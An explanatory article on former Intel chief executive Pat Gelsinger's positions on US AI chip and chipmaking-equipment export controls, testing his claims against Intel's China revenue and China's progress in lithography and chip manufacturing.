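# Pat Gelsinger on AI chip export controls and US-China technology competition

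## What do the US chip controls restrict, and what was Gelsinger's stake in them?

Pat Gelsinger is an American engineer who ran the chipmaker Intel from February 2021 to December 2024. During those years, the United States cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Gelsinger supported limits on the machines but argued against broad limits on selling finished chips. He thought scarcity had improved the engineering behind the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's success in January 2025. He held these views while running, and later investing in, companies whose business the rules affect.

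### Why AI depends on a few kinds of chip

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, repeatedly, for weeks or months. An ordinary processor is slow at this because it handles relatively few calculations at a time. An AI accelerator, a chip built to train and run AI models, does thousands at once. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known accelerators, and Intel under Gelsinger sold a rival called Gaudi. Developers wire thousands of accelerators together, so each chip needs to calculate quickly and also to fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips fast enough to avoid sitting idle. A developer with weaker chips can often compensate by using more of them, but this takes more electricity, money and engineering effort.

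Much of a chip's speed depends on its process node, meaning the generation of chipmaking behind it. Engineers name nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. (The number is a label by now and no longer measures any particular part of the chip.)

Different companies, often in different countries, design chips, manufacture them and build the machines used to make them. Nvidia designs accelerators but owns no factories for them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. In China, Huawei designs accelerators and SMIC is the leading manufacturer. TSMC and SMIC buy their machines from a small group of toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML sells machines for EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Intel is unusual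 because it both designs and manufactures chips, and Gelsinger planned for it to manufacture other firms' designs as well.

### Chip-sale limits, equipment limits and the Entity List

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the US chip controls.

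Limits on chip sales cover finished chips, above all AI accelerators, and use numerical thresholds. The main measure is "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more falls under the strictest category of control. Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip, scores about 15,800.

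Equipment limits cover the machines, parts and know-how for making advanced chips. American citizens also need a licence to help an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if they ship nothing. Equipment limits take effect more slowly than a chip ban. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy accelerators is affected within months, but a factory that already has its machines can keep running them, and is held back when it tries to expand, replace worn parts or move to a smaller node. Chip-sale limits reduce revenue for Nvidia, AMD and Intel, while equipment limits reduce it for ASML, Applied Materials and the other toolmakers.

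The Commerce Department's Entity List adds restrictions on named buyers. Foreign organisations on the list need a licence to receive controlled American goods, so it can block a sale to one company that would be legal to another. Huawei has been on the list since May 2019 and SMIC since December 2020.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so an American rule would achieve little if it applied only inside the United States. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American technology, software or machines, and under the "foreign direct product rule" the US government claims authority over certain goods made abroad with them.

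### How the rules developed

Before 2018, American firms throughout the supply chain could sell China a wide range of products and services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, this trade brought the firms revenue and let China develop some competitive capabilities. EUV machines were an early exception. The Dutch government has withheld permission to ship them to China since 2019. *Balancing the Ledger*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this block should in principle keep China from making chips at two and three nanometres.

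The current system began on 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted advanced accelerators, equipment for making advanced memory, and equipment for making logic chips at roughly the 14-nanometre node and below. BIS issued this rule and the two that followed in 2023 as "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public has finished commenting. One reason was to stop buyers from stockpiling before the rules took effect, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO.

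The 2022 limit applied only to chips that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its accelerators and sold the altered versions in China. On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. These changes brought both products under the controls. BIS also widened the limits on chipmaking equipment.

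In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands imposed similar rules on the American toolmakers' foreign competitors. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July. The Netherlands did the same on 1 September for ASML's better deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, and added two older models a year later. Their rules do not match the American ones exactly, and American lawmakers have complained about the difference. A congressional report covered by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, found that toolmakers outside the United States faced fewer restrictions in China than American ones did.

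The Biden administration announced its next large package of controls on 2 December 2024, by coincidence the day Intel announced Gelsinger's departure. The package restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator, and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025 and would have set up a tiered licensing system for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

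The US then loosened its policy on finished chips. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has more than three times the October 2023 limit on the processing measure above. A January 2026 rule put the decision into effect by letting BIS consider such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A Congressional Research Service note on licence fees (2026) examines whether the government may legally take a share of the proceeds. The US did not loosen its equipment controls in a comparable way, and EUV machines remained off limits.

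### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The newest rule addresses remote access to chips. A Chinese company that could not import an accelerator could still rent one over the internet from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

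Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, puts the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance. That is roughly 760 H200s, whereas a large training cluster has many thousands. Chips at different sites are counted together if the operator runs those sites as one system. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

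The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. The stated reason is the risk of diversion to China. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad. Manufacturers already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer lacks US approval. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the administration stopped enforcing it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

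Oddly, the BIS (2026) announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Lawmakers had been blaming Commerce for weak enforcement. Some of that criticism concerns smuggling, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates the smuggled total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips in China.

Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. Three bills were already candidates for the annual defence bill in July, when Beijing condemned them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. The fullest description of the current versions comes from Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting:

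- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The H200 itself would stay available case by case, although Nvidia has stopped selling it under licence.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
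- The MATCH Act is the equipment bill. It would restrict sales and servicing of machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators softened an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China into a requirement for US permission.

The MATCH Act would extend US authority furthest into other countries' trade, and the Dutch government has called its reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

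None of the three was law as of 5 December 2026. Their prospects improved in November, after a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job for eleven days. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65% in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His estimate may be optimistic because he is an advocate, but the measures would be part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

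The administration has been less enthusiastic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox News in mid-November, "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*, 2026). Two weeks later Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, promised tighter controls if the government confirms that some of the most advanced chips reached China (Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026).

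### Gelsinger's posts and interests

As Intel's chief executive, Gelsinger had interests on several sides of these rules. Intel sold processors and accelerators, and China was its largest market by revenue. Its factories depended on equipment from ASML and the American toolmakers, and it was spending heavily to catch up with TSMC in manufacturing.

To help pay for that, Gelsinger became the leading corporate advocate of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that gives about $52 billion to chip manufacturing and research in the United States. He testified for the subsidies before a Senate committee in March 2022. That June, with the bill stuck in Congress, Intel postponed the groundbreaking ceremony for its planned factories in Ohio. The bill became law in August, two months before the first big export-control rule, and in November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion. Intel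 was seeking money from the same department that decided which of its chips it could sell to China. Companies that take the money also may not materially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

Gelsinger left Intel at the start of December 2024. In March 2025 he joined the venture capital firm Playground Global as a general partner and became executive chair of xLight, a company Playground had invested in. He was still arguing for public money in Axios' *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger discusses his new VC job*, an edited transcript. He named the CHIPS Act, tariffs and a sovereign wealth fund as the ways to bring chipmaking back to the United States, and said, "Let's bring all the big economic levers to this assignment." When the interviewer pointed out that Trump wanted to rescind the CHIPS Act, Gelsinger predicted that the president would settle on something pragmatic.

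xLight develops light sources for lithography. ASML's EUV machines make their light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. xLight wants to replace that step with a free-electron laser, which gets its light from a beam of electrons in a particle accelerator and could in principle supply several machines at once. The company's intended product is thus a component for the machines that the equipment limits keep out of China. In December 2025 xLight reached a preliminary deal with the Commerce Department for up to $150 million, in return for which the government would take an equity stake.

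## What did he say lost Chinese sales would cost Intel and American chipmaking?

In the summer of 2023, Gelsinger wanted Washington to subsidise Intel's American factories and let the company keep selling to China. He saw these requests as connected because Chinese customers helped pay for the factories. He made this case on 19 July at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual conference on foreign policy and defence, two days after Intel submitted its first application for CHIPS Act money.

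### The argument at Aspen

In the transcript of the Aspen Security Forum's *Semiconductors and National Security* (2023), Gelsinger said, without giving a source, that China takes 25 to 30% of semiconductor exports. With that much less market, he said, "I need to build less factories." He argued that sales also pay for research and the next round of manufacturing, so the industry could not lose a quarter or more of its exports, in what he called the world's fastest-growing market, and keep investing as before. He concluded that "any policies that diminish that access, simply weaken our position to invest" in American manufacturing and research.

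The CHIPS Act could not make up for lost Chinese sales by itself, because its subsidies made factories cheaper to build but did not bring them customers. Gelsinger said making chips in the United States cost 30 to 40% more than in Asia, and the subsidies were meant to close that gap.

To show how much money was at stake, he cited Intel's planned site in Ohio, where he expected to invest $30 billion before earning "a penny of revenue". Most of a chip factory's cost is fixed. The building and machines cost the same whether the factory runs full or half empty, so every lost order means that cost is spread over fewer chips.

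He wanted to limit what China could buy. In the Aspen Security Forum's machine-generated transcript, which the forum warns may contain errors, he says he wants to maximise "solid fish, not fishing rods". He almost certainly said "sell fish", meaning sell China finished chips but not the means of making them.

He also complained about the Entity List. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had promised strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, which Gelsinger paraphrased as "high walls small garden". But Gelsinger said the list had grown to more than 1,000 companies, "many of which have nothing to do with national security". He named none of them, so the complaint is hard to check. Being listed also did not always end trade, since Intel sold laptop processors to Huawei under licence until May 2024.

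Reporters soon misapplied Gelsinger's main figure, which described the industry, to Intel alone. Patterson (2023), in *Intel CEO Voices Concerns About CHIPS Funds, Export Controls*, an article for the trade publication EE Times, quoted him as saying that China represents 25% to 30% of "[Intel's] semiconductor exports". Patterson added the bracketed word. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO Says It Should Get More CHIPS Act Money Than TSMC* repeated the misreading. The mistake is easy to make because China's share of Intel's total revenue happened to be 27% that year. But China's share of Intel's sales outside the United States, the nearest thing in its accounts to exports, was about 37%. Gelsinger's claim therefore needs testing separately for Intel.

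### How much a lost market adds to research costs

Intel spent $16.0 billion on research and development in 2023, or about 30 cents of each dollar of its $54.2 billion in revenue. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that Intel lost a quarter of its sales, found no other buyers, and kept its prices and research budget unchanged. Revenue would fall to $40.7 billion, and research would take about 39 cents of each dollar. The research cost per chip sold would rise by about a third (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33).

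Losing Chinese sales would therefore raise a chipmaker's research cost per dollar of revenue, and the increase would be large if the company lost its whole Chinese market. The controls put much less than that at risk. Intel disclosed in its 2023 annual report that $3.2 billion of that year's revenue, or 6%, depended on US export authorisations. Losing all of it would have raised Intel's research cost from about 30 cents per dollar of revenue to about 31.

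Intel could hardly afford even that, since its operating income in 2023 was just $93 million. It kept about 40 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so losing $3.2 billion of sales would have cost it at least $1.3 billion, and probably more in the short run because Intel would still have had to pay for its factories. Gelsinger had good reason to worry about modest losses, although Intel's margins were thin mainly for reasons unrelated to China.

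### What happened to Intel's sales in China

Intel reports revenue by where it bills the customer. A processor billed to a laptop maker in China may end up in a laptop sold in Europe, so the figures below probably overstate Chinese demand. The figures come from Intel's annual reports, except the 2024 amount for China, which was calculated by multiplying the 29% share in that year's report by the $53.1 billion total reported by Manufacturing Dive.

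| Year | Total revenue | Revenue billed to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $79.0 billion | $23.0 billion | 29% |
| 2022 | $63.1 billion | $17.1 billion | 27% |
| 2023 | $54.2 billion | $14.9 billion | 27% |
| 2024 | $53.1 billion | about $15.4 billion | 29% |

Intel's Chinese revenue fell by $8.1 billion, or 35%, between 2021 and 2023. Its revenue in the rest of the world fell by 30%, so most of the Chinese decline doesn't appear to be the damage Gelsinger warned of. If Chinese sales had also fallen by 30%, Intel would have taken in about $1.3 billion more in 2023, equal to roughly 5% of the decline in its total revenue since 2021. Even that gap may have little to do with export controls, because Intel sold its flash-memory business in this period and pandemic port closures in China hurt demand in 2022.

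Intel's clearest direct loss came on 7 May 2024, when the Commerce Department revoked some of its licences to export "consumer-related items" to a customer in China, effective immediately. Intel disclosed the decision the next day in its *Form 8-K* (2024). It did not name the customer, but South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* identified it as Huawei, and TrendForce (2024) reported that the licences covered chips for laptops and handsets. A month before the revocation, Huawei had unveiled its first "AI" laptop, which used an Intel processor, and some American lawmakers had demanded an end to such licences. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel's licence covered the Core Ultra processors known as Meteor Lake, one of which Gelsinger had shown on stage at Aspen.

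Intel warned that its revenue for the quarter would fall below the midpoint of its forecast range of $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion. Revenue was $12.8 billion, according to Quartr's *Intel (INTC) Q4 2024 earnings summary*, or $200 million below the midpoint. This cost was imposed suddenly on a company already in trouble, but Intel's Chinese revenue for all of 2024 was still slightly higher than in 2023.

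### How little of it was AI chips

The limits on chip sales mostly cover AI accelerators, and Intel sold few of those anywhere. In July 2023, the month of the Aspen speech, Intel launched a version of its Gaudi 2 accelerator for China with 21 network ports instead of 24. The reduction satisfied the 2022 rule but no longer helped after the rule was revised in October 2023.

Intel's accounts combine accelerators with server processors, so its AI sales in China are not public, but they cannot have been large. Gelsinger told investors in October 2024 that Intel's Gaudi accelerators would miss their worldwide sales target of $500 million for the year. Even if Intel had met the target and shipped every Gaudi to China, the chips would have made up about 3% of its Chinese revenue. That revenue came largely from ordinary PC and server processors, most of which needed no licence. Even if all $3.2 billion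 of Intel's licence-dependent sales in 2023 were in China, they would have made up only about a fifth of its business there.

This weakens the link Gelsinger drew between Chinese sales and American factories. Intel had American factories but sold few of the restricted chips, while Nvidia, which had far more to lose from limits on accelerators, owned no factories. His argument better fits a much wider break in trade, in which Intel would also lose its ordinary processor business in China. Such a loss was a real concern for Intel, which told investors that trade tensions had already affected customers' ordering patterns and that Chinese chip companies were investing heavily, often with state support, in products that would compete with its own.

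### The other causes of Intel's decline

Revenue in Intel's data-centre and AI division fell from $22.8 billion in 2021 to $15.5 billion in 2023. In its annual report for 2023, Intel blamed competition and customers' shift towards GPUs, and acknowledged that long delays to two generations of its manufacturing technology had helped competitors whose chips TSMC made. Revenue from PC chips fell even further, by almost $12 billion.

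In 2024 Intel cut back on factories, much as Gelsinger had said a company with a smaller market would have to. It decided to delay construction in Ireland because it needed less capacity in the near term, and took a $755 million charge for the expected penalties. But its Chinese revenue held up that year. The company lost $18.8 billion, according to its results, and its foundry business, which runs the factories, had operating losses of $13 billion.

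Gelsinger has since put much of the blame on Wall Street and earlier managers. Wccftech (2026) reported his complaint that investors' expectations had held back his manufacturing plans. In July 2026 he said Intel had returned $79 billion to shareholders between 2015 and 2020, under leaders without a technical background, according to Benzinga's *Ex-Intel CEO Warns China-Induced Taiwan Blackout...* (2026). The show notes for a March 2026 podcast, Summation's *Fmr Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger on chips, China, and lessons from Andy*, put the figure at $70 billion. The financial commentator Wolf Richter, at Wolf Street (2024), counts $94 billion of share buybacks over 15 years and argues that Intel could have spent that money on the factories for which it was seeking public funds.

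On any of these figures, the payouts were more than twice the $30 billion that Gelsinger planned to spend in Ohio before the first sale there. Intel made most of them before October 2022, when it could still sell to China with few restrictions. Access to China therefore did not guarantee investment at home, because Intel could and did give the money to shareholders instead. Gelsinger did not stop the payouts at once. Intel paid $14.7 billion in dividends from 2021 to 2023, nearly twice its later CHIPS Act award, though it cut the dividend sharply in 2023 and suspended it in 2024.

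American Affairs, a policy journal, describes Intel's problems as "decades in the making" and leaves open whether Gelsinger's plan failed because of his performance or an impatient board. The Chinese market was at most a small part of Intel's problems during his tenure.

### Lobbying and the charge of self-interest

Gelsinger argued his case in both Washington and Beijing. Fortune (2023) reported that he visited Beijing in April 2023 and met the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, and Vice President Han Zheng. The commerce ministry said he and Wang had discussed the "security and stability" of the global chip supply chain. The heads of Qualcomm and ASML had made similar trips earlier that year.

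In July Gelsinger went to Washington with the chief executives of Nvidia and Qualcomm. They faced opposition from Representative Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China (Leonard and King, 2023, *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China*). Gallagher wanted the administration "to tighten our export controls on advanced chips". At Aspen the moderator, Steve Clemons, told Gelsinger that Gallagher had come away frustrated from a meeting with the three executives, because Congress had just helped the industry compete with China and now the industry wanted Washington to go easier on China. Gelsinger replied that no such meeting had taken place. The three had met Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Sullivan.

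BIS tightened the limits on finished chips in October. Patterson quoted an analyst who said it would be a "major double whammy" for Intel if Gelsinger got neither the subsidies nor looser controls.

The Washington Examiner responded to the speech in *Intel's Pat Gelsinger admits support for China is all about money*. It argued that the restrictions addressed a legitimate fear, shared by both parties, that China's military would use American chips in sensors and weapons targeting.

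In the speech, Gelsinger had said, "We agree on the priority of national security," and presented research as part of it. He held up an experimental quantum chip and predicted that quantum computers would probably make traditional encryption useless. He argued that the United States needed to build them first, and that Intel could pursue the work only because its chip business paid for decades of research.

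This is a fair point about American strength, but it does not address the Examiner's worry about what Chinese buyers would do with the chips. Someone who accepted his whole economic argument could still think some sales were too dangerous. The charge of self-interest is also true, since Intel stood to gain from everything he asked for, but that is only a reason to check his figures. They support a narrower claim than the one he made.

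### Public money and the danger in Taiwan

Since leaving Intel, Gelsinger has put more emphasis on state funding for chipmaking. In a July 2025 Wall Street Journal article, he called for a US sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Calcalist's *Former Intel CEO calls for US sovereign wealth fund to counter China’s* summarises his argument that America's "haphazard approach" to strategic industries cannot match Chinese state spending on quantum computing, AI and advanced chips. According to Summation's notes, he was still calling for the fund in March 2026 and had added energy and rare earth minerals to the areas he named.

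Within weeks he got something like it at Intel, his old company, when the US government took a stake of nearly 10% in August 2025. *How chips factor into a de facto US sovereign wealth fund* (2025), published by OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and public investment, explains why the arrangement is unusual. Norway's fund invests a national surplus, whereas the United States runs a trade deficit, and the US holdings come from executive decisions rather than a single fund approved by the legislature.

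Factories need orders as well as the capital a government stake provides. According to Fox Business' *Former Intel CEO warns US chip comeback still has long way to*, Gelsinger said in January 2026 that the number of silicon wafers made in America was "the only thing that matters", and that Nvidia, AMD and other chip designers still had to commit to manufacturing there. In 2023 he had wanted Chinese sales to keep American factories busy, but by 2026 he was looking to American customers.

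He also gives a security reason for bringing production home. At Aspen he called the United States "acutely dependent" on Taiwan, whose factories are close to the Chinese coast. By July 2026 he was describing how a Chinese blockade could soon cause blackouts in Taiwan, which has less than three weeks of energy reserves, according to Summify's summary of the podcast interview. "When you turn off a fab, it doesn't come back on for 90 days," he said, and he warned that the economic damage could exceed that of the Great Depression.

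That comparison is speculative, but the dependence is well documented, including at Intel. In its annual report for 2024, Gelsinger's last year in charge, the company said that all of its more advanced products relied on suppliers in Taiwan for critical components that it could not easily or quickly replace.

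## Which controls did he support, and have they held back Chinese chipmaking?

Gelsinger supported the equipment limits and said they would stop Chinese chipmaking at roughly the 7-nanometre node. Almost three years later, China's best process is still a refined version of 7 nanometres. But that process has improved more than his prediction implied, and China has begun building some of the machines it can no longer buy.

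Gelsinger accepted the controls early. On 24 October 2022, 17 days after the first big rule, he called them "geopolitically inevitable" at a Wall Street Journal conference, according to Jeong's *Intel CEO*, a report for a Korean business daily. He linked them to moving chipmaking out of Asia, which he was already lobbying for. He wanted Asia's share of production to fall from 80% to 50% by 2030, with 30% in the United States and 20% in Europe.

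Gelsinger was more specific at Davos on 17 January 2024, when Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, asked him when China would catch up. According to a machine-generated transcript (World Economic Forum, 2024), he answered that American, Dutch and Japanese policies put "a floor in the 10 to seven nanometre range", while Intel was racing to get below two nanometres. "I think this is a ten year gap," he said. He called the gap sustainable under the policies then in place, but added that China would keep innovating. He did not explain how he arrived at ten years.

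### Why an EUV machine is hard to copy

His reason was that no company, or even country, makes an EUV machine alone. He mentioned lasers from the German firm Trumpf, Zeiss's mirrors, ASML's assembly work, Japanese resist (the light-sensitive chemical that coats a wafer) and Intel's work on masks, the stencils that carry the chip pattern. China would have to reproduce all of this.

The numbers support his view. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. Even for some older machines, Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the resist. Money is a smaller obstacle, since Chinese factories spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 (James 2026,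 *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

China has an EUV prototype. Former ASML engineers helped build it in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen and finished it in early 2025, according to StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*, which draws on a Reuters investigation. The machine produces EUV light but has made no working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The team has also struggled to match Zeiss's optics (Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*). James reports that one Chinese research group has produced about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's production machines.

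A working prototype would still be far from a machine that a factory could use profitably. AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate when China might reach that stage. The Shenzhen machine resembles the demonstration models that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, and TSMC first made 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. A second method, which counts from the start of each country's EUV effort, gives 2038 to 2044.

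These dates are based on one company's history, and China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approaches worked, it can hire ASML's former staff or steal its secrets, and increasingly capable AI may speed up the research. Even so, South Korean experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that China was publicising its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions were pointless.

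### How SMIC reaches 7 nanometres without EUV

The older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. Even the best of them, immersion machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure.

Factories make finer lines by multipatterning. They print a coarse set of lines, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, then remove the original lines, leaving the film. Every line has two sides, so this produces twice as many lines at half the spacing. A second round halves the spacing again. SMIC appears to make the smallest parts of its newest transistors this way, starting at a spacing of 128 nanometres and ending at 32.

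Each round adds steps and often masks, and the layers have to line up to within a few nanometres. A wafer therefore takes longer and costs more, and a smaller share of its chips work. (Engineers call that share the yield.)

Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor is made with SMIC's newest process, N+3, which TechInsights confirmed by taking one apart (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a more detailed teardown by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a refinement of its 7-nanometre technology. TSMC uses EUV for N6, which SMIC had to do without.

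The chip does much worse on efficiency. Huawei's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work drawing only one watt. Some of the difference comes from Huawei's designs, not SMIC's factory. Yield is probably poor too, as a TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected "significant yield challenges".

Some trade press articles, including Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025), call N+3 a 5-nanometre process. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis place it in the 7-nanometre family, and the measured density supports them. So Gelsinger's floor has held, but it may not last. STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre chips without EUV, although it would take longer and cost more to develop than N+3.

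SMIC also owes its present position partly to equipment sold by Western companies. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that China bought from ASML and stockpiled before the restrictions took effect.

### The "magic line"

At the Computex trade show in Taipei in June 2024, a journalist asked Gelsinger whether the limits on American products were too strict and would create new competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO says China must make its own chips if sanctions become* (2024) gives his full answer. He called the restrictions "sort of a magic line", without saying where the line was, and said, "if that line is too restrictive, then China has to build its own chips." He said good policy meant "controlling carefully the technologies you export, particularly manufacturing technologies, and maximize product exports".

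Other reports, including TrendForce's *Intel CEO Gelsinger Indicates US Chip Restriction Could Force China to Accelerate* (2024), said he warned that strict bans would make China develop its chips faster. In his full answer, he says only that China would have to rely on its own products, and the word "accelerating" comes from the journalist's question.

Gelsinger said openly that Intel would benefit. Its products would stay attractive in China, he said, because Chinese manufacturers would find it hard to get past the floor.

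China can be forced to make its own chips even if it can't make good ones. Chinese companies usually buy good foreign chips when they can. When they can't, they buy worse Chinese ones, probably in larger numbers, which gives Huawei revenue and manufacturing experience. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 2025 system for data centres, makes up for weaker chips by linking 384 of the company's Ascend accelerators. SemiAnalysis estimated that it computes about 1.7 times as fast as a 72-chip Nvidia system while using about 3.9 times the electricity.

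This substitution requires a lot of chips, though, and the equipment limits reduce how many China can make. If those limits work well, Washington can be strict about chip sales without giving Huawei the whole market, because Huawei won't be able to fill the orders. Gelsinger's case for selling chips is therefore strongest if the equipment limits he supported don't work well.

His reasoning also applies to chipmaking equipment. A factory that can't buy American or Dutch tools has to try Chinese ones. Domestic tools made up 35% of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Chinese industry figures cited by James. The toolmaker Naura overtook KLA to become the world's fifth largest. In lithography the domestic share was only 18%, mostly older and less demanding machines. Gelsinger didn't address this side effect in his Davos or Computex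 answers, but he could reasonably argue that losing some of the market for simpler tools may be acceptable if the controls hold back China's progress on EUV, which is the hardest to copy.

### Would China have done it anyway?

The main objection to the magic line is that Beijing wanted its own chips long before 2022. State-backed SMEE was founded in 2002 to build DUV machines, a second national lithography programme followed in 2008, and the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 made EUV a goal. The Shenzhen prototype came out of a six-year government effort, so that project began around 2019. On this view, selling China more accelerators would have given it better AI in the meantime without making it less determined to replace them.

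But China's long-standing pursuit of self-sufficiency had produced little. AI Futures Project reports that SMEE has made negligible sales of its 90-nanometre machine, and argues that buying from ASML is still the best choice for any Chinese factory allowed to do so. Huawei took a central role in China's equipment industry only after US rules cut it off from TSMC in September 2020. Foreign restrictions seem to have created customers for Chinese equipment and brought in Huawei, the most capable company in the effort.

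That gives Gelsinger limited support, because the restrictions that changed Huawei's plans targeted Huawei itself and came two years before the broad limits on AI chips. They show that cutting off a customer can create a competitor, but not how much difference it would have made to keep selling China accelerators after 2022.

### How far behind is China?

The answer varies widely with what is compared. The table's first two rows use SemiAnalysis's teardown, and the last two use AI Futures Project's matching of Chinese prototypes to old ASML machines.

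| Comparison | China | Closest foreign match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | SMIC N+3, 2025 | TSMC N6, 2020 | about 5 years |
| Phone chip performance | Huawei Kirin 9030 Pro, 2025 | Leading Android phones of about 2022 | about 3 years |
| Immersion DUV machine | Prototype, 2025 | ASML machines of about 2007 | about 18 years |
| EUV machine | Prototype, 2025 | ASML demonstration models, 2006–2008 | 17 to 19 years |

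Gelsinger's ten-year figure overstates China's lag in chips and understates its lag in the machines that make them. The gap in chip density is growing slowly, however. SMIC was shipping its first 7-nanometre chips by 2022, four years after TSMC, and its N+3 process came five years after TSMC's N6. TSMC's 5-nanometre process dates from 2020. If SMIC needs until 2028 to match it, the lag will be eight years, and Gelsinger's figure may prove about right for chips.

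A factory can make a few advanced chips long before it can make millions. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion DUV machines. Planned output is about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML delivers around 130 in a typical year. Many of the Chinese machines' critical parts come from Japan, and the first machines are going to factories for testing. AI Futures Project does not expect Chinese machines to make 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale until the mid-2030s. It expects domestic DUV to increase the number of AI chips China can make and EUV to improve their quality.

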